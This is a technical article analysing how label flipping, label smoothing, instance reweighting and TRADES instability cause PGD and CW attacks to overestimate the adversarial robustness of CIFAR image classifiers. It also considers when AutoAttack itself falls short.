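Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with NoiLIn, using pair flipping instead of symmetric flipping. They then attacked it with AutoAttack and with CW-100, which runs 100 steps of PGD on the margin loss. Some of their other experiments use CW-30, the 30-step version. None uses CW-20, which is the same kind of attack with 20 steps.

| Training | Clean, best | Clean, last | CW-100, best | CW-100, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
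|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.97% | 84.76% | 49.53% | 45.12% | 48.09% | 43.30% |
| NoiLIn, pair flipping | 81.29% | 84.26% | 51.35% | 56.27% | 48.30% | 46.59% |

The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. Between that checkpoint and the last one, the pair-flipping network's accuracy rose by 4.92 points under CW-100 but fell by 1.71 points under AutoAttack. A researcher with only the CW scores would have concluded that robustness was still improving late in training and kept the last checkpoint, which was less robust.

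At the last checkpoint, pair flipping beat standard training by 11.15 points under CW-100 and by 3.29 points under AutoAttack. The lower score is always closer to the true robust accuracy, which is at most 46.59% for the network trained with pair flipping. AutoAttack succeeded where CW-100 failed on at least 9.68% of the test images for this network and at least 1.82% for the standard network.

The remaining 3.29 points are probably a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for these two networks, but when they repeated training on larger ones, the standard deviations were all below 0.6 points. The 3.29-point gain is much larger than that, while the gain at the best checkpoint is only 0.21 points under AutoAttack. Pair flipping therefore seems to limit robust overfitting, as symmetric flipping does, without making the best checkpoint noticeably more robust.

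### When the ranking reverses

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other learning-rate schedules. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually, the best pair-flipping checkpoint scored 53.09% under CW-100 and 46.75% under AutoAttack. Compared with the best standard checkpoint, it scored 3.56 points higher under CW-100 but 1.34 points lower under AutoAttack.

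The comparison is not quite fair, because the standard network used a different learning rate schedule, which divided the rate by ten at epochs 60 and 90. With symmetric flipping, the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 47.50% to 49.05% across the four schedules, so the schedule alone could explain the 1.34-point deficit.

Comparing pair flipping with symmetric flipping avoids this problem, since Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on all four schedules. These are the scores at the last checkpoint ("piecewise" is the schedule with drops at epochs 60 and 90):

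| Schedule | CW-100, symmetric | CW-100, pair | AutoAttack, symmetric | AutoAttack, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 50.36% | 56.27% | 47.93% | 46.59% |
| Multiple decay | 48.59% | 54.01% | 46.22% | 45.14% |
| Cosine | 50.59% | 56.06% | 48.08% | 45.31% |
| Cyclic | 51.41% | 55.58% | 49.05% | 47.75% |

On all four schedules, pair flipping is better by 4.2 to 5.9 points under CW-100 but worse by 1.1 to 2.8 points under AutoAttack. Using only CW-100 would therefore have led to recommending the wrong type of flipping each time.

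The gap between the two attacks was unusually large only for pair flipping. At the last checkpoint, it was 7.8 to 10.8 points for the four pair-flipping networks, and 1.4 to 2.5 points for the standard network, the four symmetric-flipping networks and six versions of label smoothing. CW-100 therefore overestimated robustness because of something specific to pair flipping, not because of softened or noisy labels in general.

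Zhang and colleagues noticed the discrepancy themselves and describe it as gradient obfuscation of the CW attack. Their main results use symmetric flipping and AutoAttack.

### Which step causes it

Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in one step of adversarial training at a time, which helps to locate the problem. They kept the noise rate fixed and measured robust accuracy with CW-30, AutoAttack and PGD-40, a 40-step attack on the cross-entropy.

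Pair flipping only in the inner step lowered robust accuracy under all three attacks, while pair flipping only in the outer step sharply raised accuracy under CW-30. The high CW scores therefore come from what the network learns from the flipped labels, since weaker adversarial examples during training are not enough to produce them.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same flipped labels in both steps, at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Robust accuracy then rose with the noise rate under PGD-40, CW-30 and AutoAttack, at both the best and the last checkpoint. The PGD-40 and AutoAttack results therefore both indicate that some of the improvement is real. The size of the PGD-40 gain would help explain the CW scores, but the paper plots the PGD-40 results without tabulating them. It describes only the CW attack as behaving strangely in the outer-step experiments, which is weak evidence that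 PGD-40 did not show the same jump.

### The small-margin explanation

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues computed the median and standard deviation of the logit margin over all the unaltered test images after every training epoch. They did this for three networks, one with standard adversarial training, one with symmetric flipping in the outer step and one with pair flipping in the outer step. Both kinds of flipping reduced the median margin. Pair flipping reduced it more, as the idealised calculation in the previous section predicts.

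They argue that a small margin makes the CW attack fail. When the margin is close to zero, the CW loss at the start of the search is also close to zero. They think this makes the gradient vanish, so the attack can't find an adversarial example.

The measurements are plausible, although they come from networks with flips in the outer step only, not the NoiLIn networks in the tables above. The argument is weakest where it infers a small gradient from a small loss, because a loss can be close to zero and still change quickly when the image changes. The cat photograph from earlier had a margin of 1.0, and the gradient of its margin loss was 0.05 at pixel A. A second photograph might have the same gradients but a margin of 0.01. CW-20 would take the same first step on both, but the second would be much easier to attack. The straight-line estimate of its distance from a wrong answer, margin divided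 by gradient, would be about 0.05/255 instead of 5/255.

The margin can also be small because all the logits are small. That would not weaken CW-20 either, because rescaling the logits does not change the signs of the margin-loss gradient.

Logit scale does matter with some other losses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* describes a PGD attack that lowered the measured accuracy of a different defence from 55% to 44% by multiplying the defence's logits by a constant.

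A small margin either makes an image easier to attack or makes no difference, unless the loss has a cut-off that sets the gradient to zero.

### The formula in the paper

The CW loss that Zhang and colleagues print does have a cut-off. Their attack maximises

$$\max\left(\max_{j \neq y} z_j(\tilde{x}) - z_y(\tilde{x}) - \kappa,\; 0\right) = \max\left(-m(\tilde{x}, y) - \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed image, m is the logit margin and κ is a positive constant. For a correctly classified image, m is positive, so −m − κ is negative and the cut-off replaces it with zero. With κ = 50, an image with a margin of 1.0 gives max(−51, 0) = 0, and one with a margin of 0.01 gives max(−50.01, 0) = 0. The gradient is zero in both cases. It would be zero for a margin of 20 as well. The loss only starts to respond when some wrong class already leads by more than κ, and by then the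 attack has succeeded.

Taken literally, then, the formula describes an attack that cannot move any correctly classified image from its starting point, whatever its margin. The formula would disable the attack equally on the standard network and the pair-flipping one. Small margins would, if anything, help the attack slightly, because the random start would more often push the image over the boundary by chance.

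The scores show that Zhang and colleagues did not run this attack. An attack that never leaves its starting point gives a score close to the clean accuracy, as happened with the network by Atzmon and colleagues. But CW-100 reduced the standard network's accuracy from 84.76% to 45.12% and the pair-flipping network's from 84.26% to 56.27%, so its gradients were clearly working on many images. The printed formula most likely has a wrong sign.

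Changing the sign of κ does not make the explanation work. The loss becomes max(κ − m, 0), which has zero gradient when the margin m is larger than κ and a nonzero gradient only when it is smaller.

An earlier piece of code suggests what the attack may really have looked like. *Friendly Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) is the public code for a different training method, by a group that includes six of NoiLIn's seven authors. Its CW attack maximises

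$$-\max\left(m(\tilde{x}, y) + 50,\; 0\right)$$

This is the usual form of the loss with κ = 50, so the gradient disappears only when a wrong class leads by 50 or more.

The attack also works normally on networks trained with correct labels. For the five networks listed with the code, scores under 30 steps of CW were within three points of those under PGD-20. One, for example, scored 46.82% under CW and 46.13% under PGD-20. NoiLIn likely used the same function, though this is not certain. If it did, small margins could not have made the attack's gradient zero.

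The label-smoothing results also count against the small-margin explanation, though less strongly. Smoothing that moves 5% of the probability to the wrong classes has an ideal margin of 5.14, the same as symmetric flipping at 5%, while moving 30% lowers the ideal margin to 3.04. At the last checkpoint, the CW-100 score was 1.94 points above AutoAttack's with 5% smoothing and 1.40 points above it with 30%. This gap should have grown with more smoothing if smaller margins weakened CW-100. Pair flipping produces smaller margins than either level of smoothing, so these results can't rule out an effect that begins only at very small margins.

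### A rival hypothesis: the wrong runner-up

Another possible cause is which wrong class the attack favors. CW-100 is untargeted, so at each step it raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class, the runner-up. Pair flipping could make the same class the runner-up for nearly every image of a given class, whether or not the attack can easily push images into that class. This is a hypothesis, not a finding of Zhang and colleagues, but a small calculation shows how it would work.

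In the CIFAR-10 list, the class after cat is deer, and the class after dog is frog. Pair flipping at a rate of 30% therefore relabels 30% of cats as deer and 30% of dogs as frogs. Suppose that a network trained on clean labels would give class k the probability $u_k$. A network that has learned the flipping perfectly gives it

$$p_k = (1-\eta)\,u_k + \eta\,u_{k-1}$$

where k − 1 is the previous class in the list. For an obvious cat, this is 70% cat and 30% deer.

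Suppose an attack gradually makes the photograph look more like a dog, so that a share s of the clean probability moves from cat to dog. The table shows the pair-flipping network's predictions and how three losses change. The untargeted loss is the margin loss that CW-100 uses. The targeted loss is the dog's logit minus the cat's.

| Share moved to dog (s) | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Untargeted margin loss | Margin loss with dog as target | Cross-entropy |
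|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | −0.85 | −2.94 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 56.0% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | −0.85 | −1.39 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 49.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 9.0% | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 12.0% | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.87 |
| 55% | 31.5% | 13.5% | 38.5% | 16.5% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.16 |

The untargeted loss does not change until s reaches 30%. Deer is the runner-up up to that point, and the ratio of deer to cat is always 30 to 70, because the network has learned that some cats are labelled "deer". Making the photograph more dog-like lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. The untargeted loss therefore does not guide the attack towards dog, although an adversarial example lies in that direction. The targeted loss and the cross-entropy both rise from the start.

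In a real network, the gradient would not be exactly zero in this region, but what remained would mostly point toward making the photograph look more like a deer. The sign step would turn even this small gradient into full-sized pixel changes. If deer is hard to reach within the budget, the attack could use all 100 of its steps there. Extra steps would not help much, because the attack would still be searching in the wrong direction.

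Symmetric flipping does not have this effect because it adds the same small probability to every wrong class. Dog therefore becomes the runner-up as soon as the photograph looks more like a dog than like any other wrong class. Ordinary label smoothing does not change the ranking of the wrong classes either, for the same reason. This explanation fits the gaps between CW-100 and AutoAttack, which were small for both methods and large only for pair flipping.

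AutoAttack would avoid the problem in two ways. APGD-T and FAB-T try each of the nine wrong classes in turn, so they target dog even when deer is the runner-up. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy, which rises whenever the model's probability for cat falls.

The hypothesis also accounts for the gap's growth during training. On the piecewise schedule, accuracy under CW-100 was 3.05 points higher than under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and 9.68 points higher at the last checkpoint. NoiLIn never lowers its noise rate, and with more noise the dog class has further to rise before it overtakes the deer class. However, more noise also makes the margins smaller, so the small-margin explanation predicts the same growth.

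The calculation is approximate because a real network learns the flipping imperfectly and NoiLIn changes the noise rate during training. Zhang and colleagues kept the maximum rate of 60%, and above 50%, pair flipping makes the wrong label more common than the correct one. The network's clean accuracy was 84.26% at the end of training, so it cannot have learned from such labels for long, but its actual noise rate could have been well above or below 30%.

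Pair flipping also brings the boundary with the paired class closer. In the same idealised network, the prediction changes once 36% of the clean probability moves from cat to deer, compared with 50% from cat to dog. Deer will therefore be the easiest class to reach for some photographs, and CW-100 will do well on them. The hypothesis requires only that deer be the wrong target for roughly one test image in ten.

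Other gradient faults could also be involved, such as imbalanced gradients, where one of the two logits in the margin loss dominates the search direction.

### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test is to record the runner-up class at each step of the CW search. On the pair-flipping network, at least 968 of the 10,000 test images withstood CW-100 but not AutoAttack. If the hypothesis is right, the runner-up for most of these images should be the paired class throughout the search, and the network should assign most of AutoAttack's adversarial examples to other classes. If the network mostly assigned AutoAttack's examples to the paired class too, for instance classifying cats as deer, the hypothesis would be wrong, because CW-100 would have been targeting the right class and failing for some other reason.

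A targeted CW attack would also test, through the scores, whether the choice of class is the problem. It would use the same loss and 100 steps, with one run for each of the nine wrong classes. If the choice of class is the problem, accuracy should fall from 56.27% to near AutoAttack's 46.59%. Nine runs are a larger search than one, so the comparison also needs nine untargeted runs from different random starts. If those lowered accuracy just as much, targeting would not explain the drop.

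The targeted attack would not rule out the small-margin explanation, because a class further down the ranking also starts with a larger margin. Two simpler measurements would separate the two accounts:

| Measurement on the pair-flipping network | If small margins make the gradient vanish | If the attack pursues the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels with a gradient of exactly zero at the first CW step | High | Close to zero |
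| CW-100 accuracy after multiplying all logits by 100 | Lower | Unchanged |

Separate scores for the four parts of AutoAttack would show whether the problem goes beyond the CW attack. If the runner-up hypothesis is right, APGD-CE, APGD-T and FAB-T should each come fairly close to the combined score of 46.59%, with Square Attack weaker, as on ordinary adversarially trained networks. If the three gradient-based parts all did badly and Square Attack found most of the adversarial examples, the network's gradients would be misleading in general.

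A PGD-40 or PGD-100 score would be informative for the same reason. Attacks on the cross-entropy and on the margin usually give similar results on standard networks, but if the hypothesis is right, the cross-entropy attack should be several points stronger than CW-100 on the pair-flipping network.

None of this needs much computing power. Zhang and colleagues have published the NoiLIn code, which includes a training option for the type of label noise and a separate script for evaluating saved networks. An epoch took about 256 seconds on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, so all 120 epochs would take about eight and a half hours.

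## Which other training choices mislead PGD and CW?

Heavy label smoothing can make both PGD and CW overstate robustness by tens of points, while pair flipping seems to have inflated mainly the CW results. Some training methods that don't change the labels have a similar effect, for example those that give some images more weight than others. With TRADES, a different random seed is sometimes enough to make the attacks overstate robustness.

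### Label smoothing without adversarial training

Fu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with very soft labels, which gave the correct class 19% of the probability and each of the others 9%. The same network trained with ordinary labels had 0% accuracy under PGD. The table compares the network trained with soft labels to an adversarially trained one.

| Attack | Label smoothing only | Standard adversarial training |
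|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD-20 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD-20 with margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| Diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

MultiTargeted restarts a margin-loss search 18 times and picks a new target class each time. The last attack makes 20 starts. It begins each one by moving the image so as to change a random combination of the logits, and then runs ordinary PGD on the margin loss. (Fu and colleagues label the APGD column "AA", but it is only one of AutoAttack's four parts.)

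PGD-20 and its margin-loss version agreed to within a point on the smoothed network, but both overestimated its robust accuracy by about 74 points. Adversarial examples made on another network would have exposed the problem. When Fu and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary network and tested the resulting examples on the other two, the smoothed network's accuracy was 8.15% and the adversarially trained network's was 85.15%. Transfer attacks are normally much weaker than white-box attacks, so a transfer attack that does far better is a strong sign of gradient masking.

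Fu and colleagues smoothed the labels by giving the original label a weight of 1 − α and spreading the remaining α evenly over all K classes. PGD scores became remarkably high once α passed 0.3 and peaked at α = 0.9.

### Why smoothing limits the margin

Let $M_i = z_y - z_i$ be the labelled class's lead over wrong class i. With smoothed labels, the cross-entropy becomes

$$L = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \neq y} M_i$$

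The logarithm is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the leads grow. The added sum rises in proportion to the leads, so the total is lowest where the two effects cancel. As with flipped labels, the margin at that point is the logarithm of the ratio between the correct class's share of the label and each wrong class's share. For ten classes, it is 4.51 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from about −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9, which fits the calculation well.

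As with pair flipping, a small margin can't be the whole explanation, because the margin-loss attack doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The shape of the loss around each image probably matters more. Smoothing pulls every training image towards the same margin, so the loss surface near the images may become nearly flat, and the remaining slope may not point to the closest boundary. Fu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which an attack moves in the direction that lowers the correct class's logit, but there is no boundary within the budget on that side. They say they have not found the underlying reason.

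### One-step training with smoothed labels

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, designed a training method to produce a falsely high PGD score. Their method, Mask-AT, works as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to η times the perturbation budget to each pixel value.
2. Take one FGSM step and cut the result back to the budget.
3. Train on the perturbed image with a smoothed label.

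At η = 6, the noise can reach 48/255. With an FGSM step of 8/255, the noise alone then determines about two thirds of the final pixel values, so the training attack is very weak. A ResNet-18 trained this way without label smoothing scored 0% under PGD-20. The score rose to about 75% as Naseer and colleagues moved more of the probability away from the correct label. Using ten training attack steps instead of one removed most of the effect.

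The tests also included larger networks, all trained with smoothed labels. Feature scattering perturbs images to change the network's internal features, and AvMixup trains on blends of clean and perturbed images. The guided attack takes 50 steps and uses a second network whose gradients are not masked, but its images must still fool the network under test.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 | Guided attack |
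|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.2% | 47.5% | 46.4% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 86.0% | 53.4% | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 40.9% |
| AvMixup | 93.2% | 72.1% | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Mask-AT | 93.4% | 74.5% | 68.4% | 29.7% |

Judging by the guided attack, PGD-20 overestimated accuracy by less than three points for the top two networks and by at least 25 points for the others. CW-20 found only some of the adversarial examples that PGD-20 missed. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with feature scattering had an accuracy of 42.9% under PGD-20, 25.8% under CW-20 and 1.1% under the guided attack.

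These results suggest that PGD measures a model fairly well after multi-step adversarial training, but badly after one-step training with heavy smoothing. Multi-step training doesn't fully prevent the problem, though. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran standard adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10 with and without a smoothing level of 0.5. Smoothing raised the PGD score by almost six points, from 45.32% to 51.15%, but none of that gain was real, because accuracy under their own stronger attack went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

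### Imbalanced gradients

The stronger attack is based on a diagnosed problem with the margin loss. An attack can raise this loss by increasing the highest wrong-class logit or by lowering the labelled class's logit. Sometimes these two goals require opposite changes to the same pixel. Ma and colleagues call the two logits' gradients imbalanced when one dominates and leads the attack in the wrong direction.

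Their example has one input x, which starts at 0 and can move between −2 and 2. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-class logit | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Wrong-class logit | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Margin loss | 0.4 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 |

Near x = 0, moving right lowers the labelled class's logit by 0.5 per unit and the wrong class's by only 0.3, so the margin loss rises. The attack therefore moves right and ends at x = 2, where the model is still correct. An attack that maximised only the wrong class's logit would move left and succeed at x = −2, even though the labelled class's logit rises on the way.

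To measure the imbalance on a real image, Ma and colleagues look only at the pixels where the two aims conflict. They add up the absolute size of the margin-loss gradient separately for the pixels that each aim dominates, then divide the larger total by the smaller. Totals of 12 and 3 give an imbalance ratio of 4, and a ratio of 1 means perfect balance. The ratio is a warning sign but can't rank models by robustness. MART, a variant of adversarial training, had a higher ratio than two other defences but was 11 and 34 points more robust than they were.

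For its first 20 steps, the margin decomposition attack only raises the highest wrong-class logit on some restarts and only lowers the labelled logit on the others. It then does both for 80 steps, using the full margin loss. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and gradually shrinks. On the model from adversarial interpolation training, the attack succeeded on slightly more images in this order (45.18%) than with the stages swapped (43.17%).

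Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences with this attack, seven of which are in the table. Sensible adversarial training stops perturbing an image once its loss passes a threshold. JARN-AT1 combines one-step training with a penalty that makes the model's input gradients look like photographs.

| Defence | CW | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.07% | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.54% |
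| Standard adversarial training | 51.49% | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.50% | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.68% | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| JARN-AT1 | 50.15% | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.55% |

CW and PGD agreed to within 0.3 points on the four defences from adversarial interpolation to sensible adversarial training, but both scores were about 25 to 37 points too high. Close agreement between the two therefore doesn't rule out a problem, although a large difference does reveal one. On JARN-AT1, CW failed while PGD came within three points of AutoAttack.

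These four defences would also have passed the usual checks for gradient masking. PGD beat one-step attacks, transferred examples did worse than white-box ones, and an attack with effectively no limit on perturbation size always succeeded. Random sampling of 100,000 points around each image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Restarts also helped little, with 100 restarts of 400 steps reducing the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy only to 70.70% on 1,000 test images.

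Margin decomposition lowered the scores of six of the 17 defences by more than two points compared with the best other untargeted attack. Ma and colleagues then combined it with a targeted version and two of AutoAttack's parts, but even that ensemble's scores were never more than 0.40 points below AutoAttack's. Trying every target class apparently avoids most of the effect of the imbalance.

### The dispute over the cause

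Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause of imbalance. Smoothing trains the network to give all the wrong classes similar scores, which they expect to shrink the gradients of those scores and let the labelled class's gradient dominate. When they added smoothing to a network without adversarial training, its imbalance ratio rose sharply and its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but the margin decomposition attack still succeeded on every image.

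In a comment on an early version of this work, Fu and colleagues called the explanation too absolute. On their smoothed network, better starting points helped the attack most, followed by larger steps and then a different loss. They concluded that smoothing causes gradient searches to get stuck in poor local optima.

The two groups may be describing different faults. APGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with very long steps, and it succeeded on nearly every image against the network of Fu and colleagues without separating the two aims. In the 2020 evaluation, the same attack left the adversarial interpolation model at 71.40% accuracy. Margin decomposition also takes long steps but reduced that model's accuracy to 45.07%, so its treatment of the loss must explain much of the difference. Diversified starting points also succeed, but this doesn't show which fault they correct, because putting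 random weights on the logits changes both the starting point and the balance of the gradients.

### Smoothing and random flipping

For a fixed model and perturbed image, symmetric label flipping at 10% has the same average effect in the outer step as label smoothing that moves 10% of the probability to the wrong classes.

Individual training steps are quite different under label smoothing and label flipping. If the model already gives a cat image a 90% probability of "cat" and splits the rest equally among the other classes, the smoothed label matches its predictions and the gradient is zero. With flipping, nine passes in ten push the cat logit up with a strength of 0.1, and the tenth pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. These pushes cancel on average, but they keep changing the model's prediction for that image.

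Zhang and colleagues compared label smoothing with NoiLIn's symmetric label flipping on a ResNet-18. With 10% smoothing in the outer step, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.60% at the best checkpoint and 43.44% at the last. With smoothing in both steps, it was 48.44% and 44.59%. Symmetric flipping had a similar best accuracy, 48.74%, but still had 47.93% at the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues again credit the variety that flipping brings, since a smoothed label that never changes is as repetitive as an ordinary one. NoiLIn raises its noise rate during training, which makes the comparison with 10% smoothing slightly unfair, but smoothing on the same rising schedule still lost 3.45 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 0.81 for NoiLIn.

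Neither method made CW-100 give misleading results here. All of these networks had ten-step adversarial training, and the fixed smoothing was far lighter than in the cases where PGD and CW failed.

### Reweighting the training images

A method can mislead PGD without touching the labels. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which keeps the ten-step attack of standard adversarial training but gives images unequal weights in the loss. It counts the number of steps κ for which an image withstands the attack and sets the weight to

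$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/10)\right)}{2}$$

With λ = 0, an image that the model misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1, one that stays correctly classified for five attack steps has 0.5, and one that stays correctly classified for all ten has about 0.00005. The weighting is meant to focus the network's limited capacity on images near a decision boundary. Under PGD-20, GAIRAT's best checkpoint scored 57.81%, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training.

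Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) retested it on the same architecture in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. Their method, MAIL-AT, bases each example's weight on the difference between the probability of the labelled class and that of the most probable other class.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT | MAIL-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.80% | 86.30% | 84.83% |
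| PGD-100 | 49.43% | 58.74% | 58.86% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 49.12% | 55.64% | 55.82% |
| CW | 53.38% | 45.57% | 51.26% |
| AutoAttack | 48.46% | 40.30% | 47.10% |

GAIRAT scored 9.3 points higher than standard adversarial training under PGD-100 but 8.2 points lower under AutoAttack. Unlike with pair flipping, CW ranked the two methods correctly. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that a defence trained on PGD can't do equally well against every attack. But standard adversarial training also uses PGD, and its PGD score was only a point above its AutoAttack score.

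PGD-20 appears to overestimate GAIRAT's robustness because of its cross-entropy loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* multiplied the logits by ten inside PGD-20. GAIRAT's accuracy dropped from 53.76% to 43.89%, while the standard model's rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. The paper's explanation is that the larger logits restore the gradient, but PGD ignores the gradient's size, so a change in its direction seems more likely.

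The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. If the cat photograph had logits of 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.05 for frog, the weights would be 0.35 for dog and 0.27 for frog, so the attack would push toward both classes at once. Multiplying by ten restores the original logits and changes the weights to 0.26 and 0.02. The attack then pushes mainly toward dog, the wrong class with the highest logit, much as CW does. This would explain why CW also did well against GAIRAT, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

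A poor choice of loss is only one of the problems. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports that GAIRAT held up under APGD but did much worse under the other three attacks in AutoAttack, including Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Wang and colleagues blame GAIRAT's reliance on the step count, which is coarse and depends on the path of the attack. One image survived 50 steps of PGD, but a version with momentum and a better choice of step size broke it at step 15. GAIRAT would have given that image almost no weight because it looked safe. Their own weights, used in MAIL-AT, recovered most of the lost robustness. But MAIL-AT still beat standard adversarial training by more than nine points under PGD-100 and lost to it by 1.4 points under AutoAttack, so reweighting seems to inflate PGD scores even with a better measure than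 the step count.

### Unlucky runs of TRADES

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. These are the scores for two of them:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
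| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network has higher clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy but is about half as robust. Choosing checkpoints by their PGD score, as Li and colleagues did, makes PGD more misleading, because the epochs with masked gradients are likely to have the highest scores.

They repeated each setting ten times and called a run unstable if its PGD-10 score was at least eight points above its Square Attack score. β is the weight on the TRADES term that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images.

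| Weight β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At β = 3 with batches of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, only one of 18 runs was unstable, at β = 1. Zhang and colleagues used β = 6 in their NoiLIn experiments, so their CIFAR-10 results for TRADES are probably free of this fault. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still describes gradient masking, including the kind found in TRADES, as an unsettled problem.

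The likely cause is the loss term that ignores the label. The training attack pushes the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed images apart, and the outer step brings them together. Training can lower this term by making the model robust or by making the attack's gradients useless. In one unstable run, the term's gradient spiked repeatedly in the epoch when the instability began, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady. In some later epochs, the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones.

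Li and colleagues detect the change with the first-order stationary condition, which measures how much room for improvement an attack has left:

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0, g\rangle$$

Here $x^0$ is the original image, $x^k$ is the attacked image and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. The value is zero when no permitted change would raise a linear approximation of the loss any further. In the unstable runs, the value rose sharply while the PGD score barely changed.

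Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches after an epoch with a high value, and they never keep a checkpoint from such an epoch. With the same seeds, this raised the average AutoAttack score from 12.92% to 19.99% and lowered the PGD-10 score from 27.63% to 24.50%.

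## When is AutoAttack itself not enough?

For ordinary adversarially trained models, robust accuracy is usually only a small fraction of a percentage point lower under stronger attacks than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by much more when a model contains an unusual component, behaves randomly or alters its input before classifying it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack.

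AutoAttack runs with the same settings on every model, so it can't adapt to a particular model. Three of its four attacks use the model's gradients, so a model component that makes them unreliable can weaken all three at once, leaving only Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Croce and colleagues mention a further risk, that researchers who know the test in advance will develop defences that happen to do well on it.

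### Stronger attacks on ordinary models

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a program that builds an ensemble from a pool of candidate attacks. The ensemble starts empty, and in each round AutoAE adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. For example, it would choose an attack that breaks 30 more images in 10 steps over one that breaks 100 more in 50, because the first breaks three images per step and the second breaks two. It stops when no candidate breaks more images or when the total would exceed 1,000 steps. On the model and images used to build it, the ensemble's success rate is provably at least 63% of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in as many steps.

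Liu and colleagues used two fairly weak CIFAR-10 models to build their ensembles, then ran the ensembles on 45 much stronger models. On 29 of these, the score was lower than in any earlier evaluation. But the improvements were tiny. On the ten strongest CIFAR-10 models with the usual budget of 8/255, AutoAE's scores were at most 0.09 points below AutoAttack's.

The guided attack of Naseer and colleagues, which takes directions from a second network, left a standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 44.0% accuracy, the same as AutoAttack. On TRADES it left 52.8%, compared with AutoAttack's 53.1%. The largest difference on an ordinary model was 1.8 points, for TRADES on the house-number dataset SVHN. On the network trained with feature scattering, whose gradients are masked, the guided attack was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 40.9% accuracy compared with 36.6%.

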